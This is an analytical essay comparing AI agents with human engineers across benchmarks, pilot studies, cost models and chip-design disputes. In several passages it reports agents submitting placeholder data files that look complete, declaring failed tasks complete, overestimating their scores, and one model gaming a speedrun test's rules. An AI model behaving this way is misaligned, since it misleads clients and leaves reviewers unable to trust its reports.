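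### When expert advice lowers the score

In a third set of runs, the agents received the structured request and the contributor's knowledge of how to do the task. The mean score fell slightly, from 77 to 74 over 142 matched pairs, and the success rate fell from 79% to 68%, even though one would expect the added knowledge to help.

The evidence that advice does harm is fairly weak. The score rose in 40 pairs, fell in 59 and stayed the same in 43. If advice made no difference and the pairs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 59 to 40 would still occur about 7% of the time. The pairs are not independent either, because up to 18 of them share each task. Six of the 15 additional failures came from one task, selecting an RC model, where the advice encouraged heavier testing and more complicated models, and the number of successful runs fell from 12 to 6. Another four came from problems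 with the computing environment, which the advice can hardly have caused unless it led agents to rely on missing tools.

The heat pump task shows more clearly how advice could hold an agent back. The engineer's method had missed a separate mode in which the heat pump runs when it is cool outside. Of the 18 runs that received this method, 15 followed it step by step and got exactly the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven runs compared predictions with measurements at each outdoor temperature, found the extra mode and scored between 99.5 and 100. At least eight of these had not received the method, since only three of the advised runs departed from it.

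This is the pilot's best evidence that agents can improve on an engineer's work. The scoring program compared the deliverables with separate ground-truth data. If it had used the engineer's model as the answer key, it would have given the better models lower scores. A difference of five or six points does not show how much the improvement is worth to a client, which depends on how often the heat pump runs in cool weather.

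Jiang and colleagues suggest telling agents what to achieve and what to check, and leaving the method open. That fits the heat pump result, but it may not suit every office. A firm may want all its engineers to use one method so that a reviewer can follow the calculation quickly, and it might accept a slightly worse model to get that. The effect of advice also varied between agents. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 12 points on average with advice, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored lowest without it, gained 3. Weaker models may benefit more, but one model is not enough to tell.

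### Missing tools and placeholder files

The Claude and GPT models did not have the same chance to succeed on every task. The harness for the GPT models had no network access, so those models could not reach the online service that the weather task depends on. On the test of a building's response to the grid, the GPT agents did not run EnergyPlus, a building simulation program, and instead used surrogate models, which are simplified imitations of a simulation. The Claude agents searched the computer, found an installed copy of EnergyPlus and scored 100 on every run with the structured request.

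The three Claude models average about 81, and the three GPT models about 73. The GPT models would draw level if they gained an average of 32 points on these two tasks alone. Jiang and colleagues say that the affected runs need to be repeated. Until then, the comparison between the families is not informative, and the overall results are somewhat too low. The grader attributed 11 of the 30 failures on structured requests to the environment. If all 11 had succeeded, the overall success rate would have been 87% instead of 79%.

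Searching for EnergyPlus arguably counts as a skill, since an engineer who finds that a program is missing looks for it or asks the IT department. But even a skilled engineer can't download weather data when the network connection is disabled.

Some agents that lacked a tool submitted files that looked complete. On the weather task, the nine runs mentioned earlier earned 50 points for placeholder values, nearly twice the 27 points that an engineer earned for a finished calibration on another task. Eight runs on the grid-response task delivered surrogate results and a placeholder for the simulation model.

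The placeholder weather files have little effect on the averages. Even if all nine came from runs with a structured request, they contributed only about three of the agents' 78 points. But for a client, such a file can be worse than an empty one, because invented temperatures could pass unnoticed into a cooling calculation and lead to equipment of the wrong size. An empty file would stop the work until somebody found the data. Jiang and colleagues also worry that as agents become more capable, engineers will check their work less while failures become harder to see.

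The check on the engineer's own deliverable could not have revealed this weakness, because that deliverable contained real data. A deliberately wrong submission like those FrontierCode's task writers use, such as a file of placeholders, would have revealed it. The testers could also record whether the agent said that the values were placeholders, since an engineer can deal with a gap they know about.

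### How to strengthen the comparison

The pilot supports a narrower claim than its headline scores suggest. When an engineer who has already solved a modelling problem specifies the data, the files and the pass marks, current agents usually meet those marks within minutes. This is useful to a firm that wants to hand over well-defined calculations. The pilot does not show how the agents compare with engineers who start from the same brief.

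More tasks would help, because eight give a very imprecise average. If the spread between tasks were 25 points, as in the PLE example, the average gap between agents and engineers would be uncertain by about 21 points either way. The observed six-point gap would then be compatible with a clear lead for either side. Repeated runs of the same configuration would show how much of the difference between models is chance, but they would not make up for the small number of tasks.

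The pass marks should come from the purpose of the work. For a model of room temperature, the testers could ask how large an error would change the choice of equipment and how accurately the temperature can be measured. Strachan and colleagues put that accuracy at 0.5 to 1 °C for the average of a room, so requiring much closer agreement would make little sense in their experiment. Some contributors would fail their own tasks under such pass marks. The testers should keep those tasks, because removing them would automatically return the human success rate to 100%.

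The most valuable addition would be at least two more engineers per task who had not worked on the project. Each would start from the initial request, could ask questions, and would hand in a first deliverable. They would then receive the structured request and revise their work. The first deliverable would show how well engineers cope with an incomplete brief, and the revised version would give a fairer comparison with the agents' score of 78.

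The pilot probably did not do this because of the cost. All 414 agent runs cost about $253, while one engineer repeating the shortest project at $100 an hour would cost $800. With a limit of eight hours per task, two engineers for each of the eight tasks would cost at most $12,800. The limit could be useful even for a project that originally took 160 hours. If the new engineers finished it within a day of receiving the structured request, most of the original hours had probably gone into defining the problem and gathering the data, and the agents' 9 minutes should be compared with that day.

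## Equal conditions: time, tools, attempts and cost

If new engineers repeated the Buildrix projects, an eight-hour limit would put most of them under pressure, but it would seem to make no difference to agents that finish in nine minutes. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the tester wants to hold equal.

Equal conditions can mean that the engineer and the assistant get the same elapsed time, the same budget for wages or computing, the same information (the brief, files and background knowledge), or the same tools (software and reference material). A tester can also let each work under its normal conditions, with colleagues and office templates for the engineer and ten parallel runs overnight for the assistant.

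The winner can depend on how these conditions are set. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour would score 20 on a cable schedule after one hour and 85 after eight, while an assistant that costs $5 an hour would score 60 after one hour and 65 after eight. The assistant would win with a one-hour limit but lose with an eight-hour limit. With a budget of $100 each, the assistant would win because the budget covers only one hour of the engineer's time. If the task files omit an office standard that the engineer knows by heart, the engineer might win even with the one-hour limit.

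To test how well an assistant reasons compared with a human engineer, a researcher should give both the same information and tools. A firm deciding which of them should do its next job should instead compare their performance under normal working conditions and their total costs, because it has no reason to impose the researcher's restrictions.

### RE-Bench: people and agents on the same clock

METR's RE-Bench (2024) is the best example of a comparison under equal time. Kwa and colleagues group its seven machine-learning engineering tasks by what the solver has to improve. Two tasks measure speed, such as writing a fast program for a graphics processor. Three measure how well a language model predicts text, such as repairing a model with scrambled embeddings. The other two measure how often a model wins or succeeds, such as getting an older model to solve programming-contest problems. Sixty-one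 experts made eight-hour attempts, with instructions to score as high as they could.

Seconds, prediction errors and win rates cannot be averaged directly, so RE-Bench rescales each result:

*s* = (*r* − *r*_start) / (*r*_ref − *r*_start)

Here *r* is the solver's result, *r*_start is that of the working solution everyone starts from, and *r*_ref is that of a reference solution. A solver scores 0 for no improvement and 1 for matching the reference. For the speed tasks, *r* is the logarithm of the running time. If the starting program takes 64 seconds and the reference takes 4, a program that takes 16 seconds scores 0.5, because it achieves one of the two fourfold speedups between the starting program and the reference. Without the logarithm, it would score 0.8.

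*Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI report, states that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts with a two-hour budget, but the humans outscored the agents two to one at 32 hours. These ratios don't show the absolute scores. A fourfold lead could be 0.4 against 0.1 or 0.04 against 0.01, and in the second case neither side would have achieved much.

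The human result for the 32-hour budget is the best of several eight-hour attempts, so it partly reflects the strongest member of a small group. No expert worked on a task for the full 32 hours. The testers also split the agents' time. Some agents did best with many half-hour attempts (64 in 32 hours), and others with fewer two-hour attempts. The result therefore shows that people gained more than agents from a larger total budget, but not how either would perform on a single 32-hour project.

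The short budget probably put people at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to skill. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of people working on METR's tasks and found that these people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. But the RE-Bench experts could use AI tools, so the comparison was partly between agents and people with AI help. That help may have raised the experts' scores.

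### What newer models do with more time

RE-Bench's original results are now out of date. METR later added its tasks to the larger set used to estimate time horizons, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an expanded version of that set as nearly saturated. *AutoLab* (2026) has a similar speed task, in which the starting program takes 750 milliseconds and the reference solution takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the time to 18 milliseconds after about 40 minutes of work, which would score about 1.85 on RE-Bench's scale.

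*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 26 longer tasks, five of them in physical engineering. In one of these five, the agent designs an electric aircraft, and a simulator that it cannot run then tests the design under 34 conditions. Time limits range from 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology allows. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 54.6%. The leaderboard includes no people, so this score cannot be compared with RE-Bench's human results. The score is also lower because the benchmark selected tasks that agents found difficult.

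RE-Bench found that the lead changed between agents and people as the time limit grew, and the same now happens between models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points with an eighth of the time limit or less. The two are level at a quarter of the limit, and Fable leads by 10 points at the full limit. When models are compared at equal cost instead, GPT-6.1 Sol scores highest for budgets between about $0.33 and $50 per attempt. At the full time limit, Fable costs $105 per attempt and Astra $235, excluding the graphics processors that seven of the tasks require.

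Time limits and cost can favour the system with the lower final score. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming, Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks after ten minutes and Fable had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at around 31 minutes and had solved 67.1% by the end of the hour, compared with Astra's 63.1%, but it cost $7.90 per task and Astra cost $3.56. A laboratory that needs results within ten minutes, or one that pays by the task, might sensibly choose Astra.

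A longer time limit can affect the result even when the extra time goes unused. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft design instead of four. Its score rose by 14.3 points, though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. A tester who announces the same limit to both sides may therefore be giving them different instructions, because an engineer might treat eight hours as a deadline, while for a model it might act as a guide to how thorough to be.

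People did better than AI in recent comparisons on long, open-ended work. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent completed substantial engineering work, but neither of its papers made real progress on the research problem, and experts rejected both. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic also judged the model to be well below the company's own researchers and engineers in AI research. That judgement may not hold for long, since Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Fable 5.1 on OWE-Bench.

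### Repeated attempts

Assistants are cheap enough to run several times on the same task. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

Attempts are seldom independent, because a model that misreads a drawing once will often misread it again. On METR's tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third. It always succeeded on half of the rest and always failed on the other half. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula gives 97% as the share of tasks solved within five attempts. The real figure would be about 66%, because extra attempts help only on the mixed third.

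Several attempts also help only if someone can recognise a good design. If a client picks one of the five designs at random, the chance of success is still 0.3. If a checker accepts 90% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones, and the client takes the first design that passes, then after up to five attempts the client has a good design 61% of the time, a bad one 32% of the time and none 7% of the time. A hundred attempts would raise the chance of a good design only to 66%, because about a third of the designs that pass this check are bad.

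In OWE-Bench, choosing among eight attempts by their results on the practice cases raised the score on the hidden cases by 6.4 points, about half the gain from a perfect choice. About one in seven software attempts passed every practice check but scored zero on the hidden cases. A best-of-eight score that uses the hidden grader to choose the attempt, such as Fable's 68.3%, therefore shows what is possible when the client already knows the answer.

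More attempts can also mean less time for each. Cole and colleagues gave two models either one full-length run or two half-length runs, from which one was chosen. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average. The number of attempts can also affect rankings. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests the planning of laboratory experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 scored almost the same with one attempt each, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead when the best of ten attempts counted.

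If the assistant gets several attempts, the human engineers should too. Suppose an engineer produces an acceptable design 60% of the time and an assistant does so 30% of the time. If only one attempt has to succeed, an assistant with five independent attempts has an 83% chance of success. That is higher than one engineer's 60%, but two engineers working independently would reach 84%.

Firms usually pay a second engineer to review a design rather than repeat it, which is usually a better use of the money. A test that leaves out this review compares the assistant with an engineer's draft. If the reviewer finds 80% of the faulty designs and the designer then corrects them, the success rate rises from 60% to 92%. A second, equally good and independent reviewer would raise it to about 98%. However, two reviewers from the same office may misread the code in the same way, and two copies of one model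 are even more likely to do so.

### What a finished design costs

If an AI run costs a few dollars, the finished design costs more, because somebody has to write the brief, check the result and correct any faults. Some faults will get through, and their expected cost is the chance of missing one multiplied by the damage it does. An engineer's design has all of these costs too, plus wages.

The following table covers two invented jobs, with engineers' time priced at $100 per hour. Briefing a colleague takes 15 minutes, and briefing an assistant takes 65 minutes, the median in the Buildrix pilot.

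| Cost | Cable schedule, engineer | Cable schedule, assistant | Building model, engineer | Building model, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the brief | $25 | $108 | $25 | $108 |
| Doing the work | $400 | $5 | $4,000 | $3 |
| Checking | $100 | $300 | $100 | $100 |
| Correcting | $19 | $76 | $30 | $60 |
| Missed errors | $200 | $800 | $25 | $50 |
| **Total** | **$744** | **$1,289** | **$4,180** | **$321** |

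The engineer's cable schedules have a serious fault 10% of the time, and the assistant's 40% of the time. The reviewer finds 95% of these faults, and each one found takes two hours to correct. A missed fault costs $40,000 because a contractor has to replace installed cables. Checking the assistant's schedule takes three hours because the reviewer has to go through all 32 circuits without a colleague to explain the choices.

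Although its run costs $5, the assistant is the more expensive option here because of missed faults. Without the row for missed faults, it would be slightly cheaper than the engineer, at $489 against $544. On these assumptions, the engineer is cheaper whenever a missed fault costs more than about $3,700. If the assistant's fault rate fell to the engineer's 10%, its total would drop to $632, making it the cheaper option.

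The building model predicts room temperatures, and a program can check its predictions against measurements that the solver has not seen. The engineer needs 40 hours. The fault rate is 10% for the engineer and 20% for the assistant. The check finds three-quarters of the faults, and each correction takes four hours. A missed fault wastes only $1,000 of energy before somebody notices. The assistant is now 13 times cheaper, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

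The cost of checking can also change which assistant is cheaper per good deliverable. In the EngiWorld tests by Gao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 cost $18.78 per task and scored 44.7, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.80 and scored 25.9. If these scores are treated as success rates, a good deliverable costs about $42 from Claude and $3 from DeepSeek. If checking each deliverable costs another $100, those figures rise to $266 and $389, because the buyer also pays to check the failures. Claude becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $24, or 15 minutes of an engineer's time.

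Assistants give little warning of which results need the most attention. GPT-5.6 Sol declared the work complete in 87% of the EngiWorld tasks it failed, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%. In one run, the assistant cut a channel into the wrong face of a part and reported that it had met every requirement. All 14 models in OWE-Bench also overestimated their scores on the hidden cases, by 21 points on average. A reviewer who relied on the assistant's report to decide how carefully to check the work would miss many of the faults.

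Even a simple time measurement may take a lot of work to check. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Fable cut the record from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, but some of its other apparent gains came from exploiting the rules of the test, and people had to do substantial regrading to tell them apart from the real improvement.

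### Software, company standards and colleagues

Tests often withhold things that engineers rely on, sometimes from only one side of the comparison. *FrontierCS* (2025) compared models with human experts on computer science problems, but the models could not run code or use any other tool, and their first answer was final. A low score under those rules is weak evidence of how an assistant would perform if it could test its own work. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave its agents the literature search, datasets and web access that a human researcher would use, with limits of $10 and 12 hours. Their tools were roughly equal to a human's, but their budget was far smaller, since $10 would pay for six minutes of a researcher's time at $100 an hour.

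The same software can also be harder for one side to use. EngiWorld runs professional programs either through typed commands or through the screen, mouse and keyboard. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 with typed commands and 2.0 through the screen. Many engineers would probably find typed commands harder. Giving each side the interface it normally uses seems fairer than making both use the same one, as long as the final files must meet the same requirements.

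The cost comparison should also include commercial software. A licence that costs $3,000 a year adds only $2 an hour for an engineer who uses it for 1,500 hours. If an assistant needs its own licence at the same price and uses it for 20 hours a year, the licence adds $150 an hour. A firm also has to check whether its licences allow automated use.

Extra time can be worthless to an agent that lacks necessary information. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied the time budget and the information agents received on a task about estimating redshifts, which astronomers use to work out galaxies' distances. Without extra information, agents with a larger budget scored worse than those with a small one (−0.71 against −0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect), apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. A larger budget helped when agents had a description of the interface. With the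 full protocol, every run matched the reference score at every budget.

A firm may have its own standards for spare capacity, preferred suppliers and the layout of calculations that no public code contains. Testers usually leave these out of the tests, which understates what the firm's own staff can do. A firm can write its standards down once and include them in every brief, so the cost per job falls as the assistant does more jobs.

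Web access is a poor substitute for private knowledge. In OWE-Bench, letting agents search a saved copy of the web made no measurable difference to their scores, partly because they usually already knew the relevant published methods.

Colleagues are harder to provide in a test. An engineer who is unsure about a clearance can usually ask the person at the next desk and get an answer in two minutes. A tester could give both sides the same person to ask, with the same project knowledge, and record every question and the time it takes to answer. The cost of that time would be added to each side's total, so an assistant that asks 40 trivial questions would lose some of its price advantage. Asking the right question might also let an engineer finish hours earlier.

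## When the yardstick is an existing human design

Testing engineers and an assistant under equal conditions takes a lot of experts' time, so developers often have the assistant try to improve on something people have already made instead, such as a circuit in a commercial chip or the code behind a published paper. The developers don't have to recruit anyone, and the original designers made their work for real use rather than for a test.

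Suppose a consultancy's cable schedule costs $100,000 to install, and an assistant finds one that meets the same requirements for $92,000. The client could save 8%, regardless of how the assistant found the schedule. But the assistant is not necessarily the better designer, because the engineers may have stopped once their schedule was within budget. If the client had asked them for the lowest possible price and given them another week and an optimisation program, they might have reached $90,000. Finding out would require a live human baseline in which engineers work toward that new goal.

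The assistant also has the advantage of going second, because the existing schedule shows that a solution exists and provides a figure to beat. If the developer lets the assistant try 50 changes and keeps the best, the other 49 don't count against it. But a design that experts have refined for years may leave very little to gain, so a 3% improvement can be impressive in one case and trivial in another.

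### Google's chip layouts

The best-known dispute over such a comparison is about computer chip layout. A block of a chip contains large components called macros, which are mostly memories, and up to millions of tiny logic circuits called standard cells. Engineers can spend weeks or months placing the macros, because they can't tell how good a layout is until slow software has worked out the rest of the block.

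Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021), in the *Nature* paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained an AI agent to do this by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The agent places the macros one at a time on a grid, and another program then places the cells. The reward is

*R* = −(*W* + *λC* + *γD*)

where *W* is the estimated length of the wires, *C* measures congestion (how many wires compete for the same space), *D* measures how densely the parts are packed, and *λ* and *γ* are weights. To estimate the wire needed to connect a group of points, the program draws the smallest rectangle around them and adds its width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), that gives 3 + 4 = 7. The estimate is fast enough to repeat many thousands of times, but it is only a stand-in for what the client cares about, which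 is the speed, power use and area of the finished block.

The agent first trained on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that it could then lay out a new block in under six hours, and that its layouts were as good as or better than those of Google's engineers on all the key measures. Google used the method for its next TPU.

The engineers in this comparison had good reason to do well, since they were working on a real product. But Google kept the TPU blocks confidential and published little about who the engineers were or how long they had worked on each layout, so nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison.

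In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California San Diego took the code that Google had released, rebuilt the missing parts and ran it on public chip designs. They compared the agent's layouts with those produced by human experts, a commercial tool from the software company Cadence, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve it, and also accepts some that make it worse, though fewer as it goes on. Annealing usually beat the agent on the agent's own reward, and the experts and the commercial tool generally produced better finished layouts than the agent did.

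Cheng and colleagues also found that Google's code grouped the standard cells using positions from a commercial design program, a step the *Nature* paper had not described. When they replaced these positions with a single meaningless point, the wires in the finished layout became 7 to 10% longer. Some of the agent's apparent skill may therefore have come from the commercial program.

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Igor Markov (2024) focused on the baselines. Google had compared the agent with its own unnamed engineers and with academic software, but not with the commercial tools that chip companies use to place macros. He also objected that the six hours left out the time needed to produce the starting positions. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, so he, like Google, had an interest in the outcome.

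Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). Their strongest point is that Cheng and colleagues did not test the published method. They list the following differences.

| Condition | Google's paper | San Diego test |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on earlier blocks | 20 blocks | None |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 |
| Graphics processors for training | 16 | 8 |
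| Chip technology | 7 nanometres or less | Mainly 45 and 12 nanometres |

They add that the San Diego team stopped training before the agent had finished improving. They also report that they removed the starting positions and saw no loss of quality.

Leaving out practice is a serious flaw in the test, because the main idea of the *Nature* paper was that an agent could learn from earlier layouts. But the critics had some excuse, because the documentation of Google's public code had said that, on one test chip, results without practice were comparable to or better than the paper's results with it. In 2025 the San Diego group published an updated assessment that included practice and a stronger version of annealing, and annealing again did better. More computing power would probably also help annealing, so giving more only to the agent would be unfair to annealing.

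Google's best evidence is that it used the layouts in production chips. By 2024 it had used the method, now called AlphaChip, in three generations of TPU, for 10 blocks in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. It reported that the wires were on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. A bad layout in a production chip is very expensive, so the TPU team must have trusted these.

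The percentages are harder to interpret if they cover only the blocks for which the team chose AlphaChip's layout. Suppose the agent's wires are 6% shorter than the engineers' on one block, 2% shorter on another, 2% longer on a third and 6% longer on a fourth, so that neither side is better overall. If the team picks the layout with shorter wires each time, it uses the agent's for the first two blocks, where the wires are 4% shorter on average. The team still gains from having a second layout to choose from, which may be the real value of such a tool.

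*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 while it investigated the complaints. In the same month, Kahng withdrew an admiring commentary on the paper that the journal had published in 2021. A year later, *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. The paper has not been retracted, but the technical dispute continues because each side's strongest evidence comes from different chips. Google's production record supports the claim that the agent produces layouts good enough to manufacture, and sometimes better than those of the company's own engineers. The claim that it beats the best other methods with the same computing power has much weaker support, and public tests so far suggest that it does not.

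### OpenAI's chip and AMD's circuits

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes work on its own AI chip, Jalapeño, on products of the chip maker AMD, and on processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), gives the main figures. The goal for Jalapeño was to make the arithmetic circuits smaller. In one multiplier, a model's changes reduced the standard-cell area by about 15% and shortened the delay from two clock cycles to one. An adder also shrank by about 15%, with no change in delay. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the cell area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and its matrix unit by about 10%.

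The baseline is the circuit before the model changed it. The whole chip shrinks by much less than the vector and matrix units do. If the vector unit took up 10% of the chip and the matrix unit 30% (both figures are guesses), shrinking them by 13% and 10% would reduce the chip's total area by 1.3% plus 3%, or 4.3%.

OpenAI confirmed the improvements when it tested the manufactured chip, which is good evidence that the smaller circuits work. The 13% is still partly a calculation because it compares a circuit that OpenAI built with one that it did not, though design software can compute the area of an unbuilt circuit fairly accurately. It is less clear how much OpenAI's engineers would have saved with the same effort on the same circuits.

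AMD's circuits are harder to improve on, because the company had already optimised them heavily. OpenAI's models rewrote the code that describes important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. In a next-generation AMD processor the gains were below 10%. AMD has used some of the changes in chip designs that it recently sent for manufacture, and has put others into its production files for later versions. As with Google's TPUs, a company's decision to risk its own product on a design is more convincing evidence than a benchmark result. AMD's decision is also more independent evidence than Google's, because AMD did not make the models.

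The 14% is the best result, not the average, and without the number of blocks the models worked on, we can't tell how often they failed to find anything. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also describes the gains as about a year's normal progress in under five months. This claim about engineers compares the project with AMD's usual pace, but chip engineers normally divide their year among many tasks. A team with five months, one goal and the same computing budget might also have beaten that pace.

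An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), compares AI with people more directly. OpenAI's engineers used AI to write programs for selected parts of a language model that runs on the chip. These programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the versions human experts had already written. OpenAI notes that these figures apply only to the selected parts. If those parts took 40% of the running time and became 1.8 times as fast, the total running time would fall to 0.6 + 0.4/1.8, or 82% of the original, and the whole model would run about 1.2 times as fast. The experts' programs may also have been first versions for a chip that was only months old. If so, the same experts might have made similar gains on a second attempt.

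The announcement also compares Jalapeño with rival chips, and the result depends heavily on the operating conditions. On one public language model, Jalapeño produced about 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 when both ran at their peak. At the fastest response speed that the GB200 could reach, Jalapeño produced 53.7 times as much, because the GB200 can serve very few users at that speed. Both ratios are correct, but neither measures what AI contributed to the design, since people and AI models worked on Jalapeño together and its makers had different aims from Nvidia's. Similarly, either an assistant's design or an engineer's can be far ahead under conditions that the other was never meant for.

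### Three prototypes and a talking device

Some recent demonstrations have no existing design to beat and test only whether the assistant's device works. In its November 2026 announcement on physical engineering, OpenAI describes a device that it designed with its model GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), the device lets a user talk to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI wanted to find out whether Astra could create it without direct human changes. Astra worked out what the device had to do, designed its appearance, its case and the structure that holds the parts in place, chose the components, laid out the circuit board and wrote the software.

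Two employees supervised this as a side project and finished the design in less than a week. A contract manufacturer then produced a small batch of prototypes in under a month. The design was not ready for mass production. Astra had not always allowed for the limits of the manufacturer's equipment, tolerances (how far a part's dimensions may deviate) or details that people need to assemble the device. 凤凰网 reports that fixing this would take several more rounds of review and changes.

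People who are barred from changing a design directly can still criticise it, ask for another version and choose the one they like. Two hardware specialists who do this well contribute a lot of engineering. To compare the project with ordinary practice, OpenAI could have asked two similar employees to design the same device without Astra. They might have taken a month, but they might also have included the tolerances.

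Anthropic's *Testing Claude on real-world electronics design* (2026), published six days later, describes a similar test with three devices: a speakerphone, a hub for a voice assistant and a handheld virtual pet. All three prototypes worked without fixes to their circuitry. About a year earlier, Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board and had trouble designing parts that fitted together. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) names the model and the builder, and adds that the designs included the choice of components and the firmware (the software built into a device).

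As with OpenAI's device, there is no comparison with engineers. Diode Computers, which designs and makes circuit boards, had also helped to train earlier Claude models on electronics, so it was not a neutral judge. However, a builder's sympathies have little effect on whether a speakerphone can carry a conversation. The statement about fixes covers only the circuitry, so the software or the case may have been changed.

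Three working devices are weak evidence of how often Claude would succeed. Even if the three were typical of what customers ask for and Anthropic made no other attempts, a model that succeeded only 37% of the time would still get all three right about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the data would not firmly rule out a rate that low. A developer that tried ten devices and presented only the three that worked would have a success rate of 30%, but its photographs would look just as good. Anthropic does not appear to have done this, since it describes asking for three devices and getting three that worked. But it chose the devices, and all three are small consumer gadgets, which are a different test from something like a motor controller for a lift.

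Independent benchmarks are a useful check on such demonstrations because their results include failures. EEBench tests AI agents on electrical engineering work, in which turning a finished circuit diagram into a board is only one step. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3% on EEBench, give or take 10 points. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same but was slower and more expensive. If 69% were the chance of producing a working design, an assistant would produce three working designs in a row about a third of the time. The demonstrations are therefore compatible with the benchmark, but someone who saw only the demonstrations would probably expect far fewer failures.

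EEBench is not entirely independent either. Its operators also develop Atopile, a system for designing circuit boards in code, which they promote for use by AI agents. Because they could gain from high scores, their conclusion that AI is still a long way from replacing hardware engineers is more credible. Posch adds that a quick prototype is an easier target than most commercial boards, which have to work in unusual conditions and pass checks by several engineers before production. Still, progress has been very fast. In a 2024 test of language models on circuit boards, the same website concluded that people might as well do the whole job by hand.

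Some benchmarks use existing designs as targets to copy. BenchCAD 2.0 tests whether a model can rebuild 3D parts and assemblies and identify the connections on a circuit board. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.594 at its highest reasoning effort, and a newer, unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.875. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% on version 2.1, a result that may not be directly comparable. Because the best possible result is a faithful copy, an assistant that strengthened a weak corner of a part would presumably lose marks. Even a perfect score therefore could not show that an assistant designs as well as the person who drew the original.

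### Why a built object counts for more

The prototypes in these demonstrations had to work despite any problems that nobody had thought to simulate, such as a part overheating or a connector sitting a millimetre too far from the opening in the case. Astra's trouble with tolerances and assembly is an example, because a design can pass every electrical check on the computer and still be awkward to put together.

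The start-up Architect Labs has presented Frostbite, a processor that exists only in simulation. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose 25 test programs, and AI agents then designed the processor largely on their own, down to the final layout. The team deleted the agents' first 141-page specification after the first circuit design showed that many of the specification's numbers were physically impossible.

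Architect Labs reports that a cluster of four Frostbite units is 4.59 times as efficient as a conventional processor core, based on the geometric mean over 25 programs. The agents could tune the design on ten of these programs, where the cluster is 6.02 times as efficient. On the other 15, which the agents did not see until the final test, it is 3.83 times as efficient. This lower figure is still large, and it is the better guide to how Frostbite would do on new programs.

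The human yardstick is weak, however. TechSpot describes the rival, which Architect Labs does not name for legal reasons, as a simple core much like those that phones use for light background tasks. The rival's designers had to make it run a great deal of existing software. Frostbite's agents could ignore that requirement, so programs for Frostbite have to be written in a new language. All the power figures for Frostbite come from models. If the real chip used twice as much power as predicted, and the rival's figure were correct, the advantage on unseen programs would fall from 3.83 to about 1.9.

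A 10% improvement in a manufactured circuit can be stronger evidence than a fourfold improvement in simulation. But a working prototype proves only that one copy works under the conditions tested. A simulation can cover thousands of combinations of temperature, supply voltage and slightly faulty parts, which would take years on a test bench. Engineers normally want both kinds of evidence before they approve a product.

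### Beating the authors of published research

FrontierCS 2, a computer science benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, uses existing human work as its yardstick but also counts the failures. Testing a new design in this field takes few resources. Faisal (2026) describes the method in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*. The Berkeley team took 48 published papers whose authors had released their code, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, and left the rest in place. An AI agent then has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement, which is run once against a set of hidden tests.

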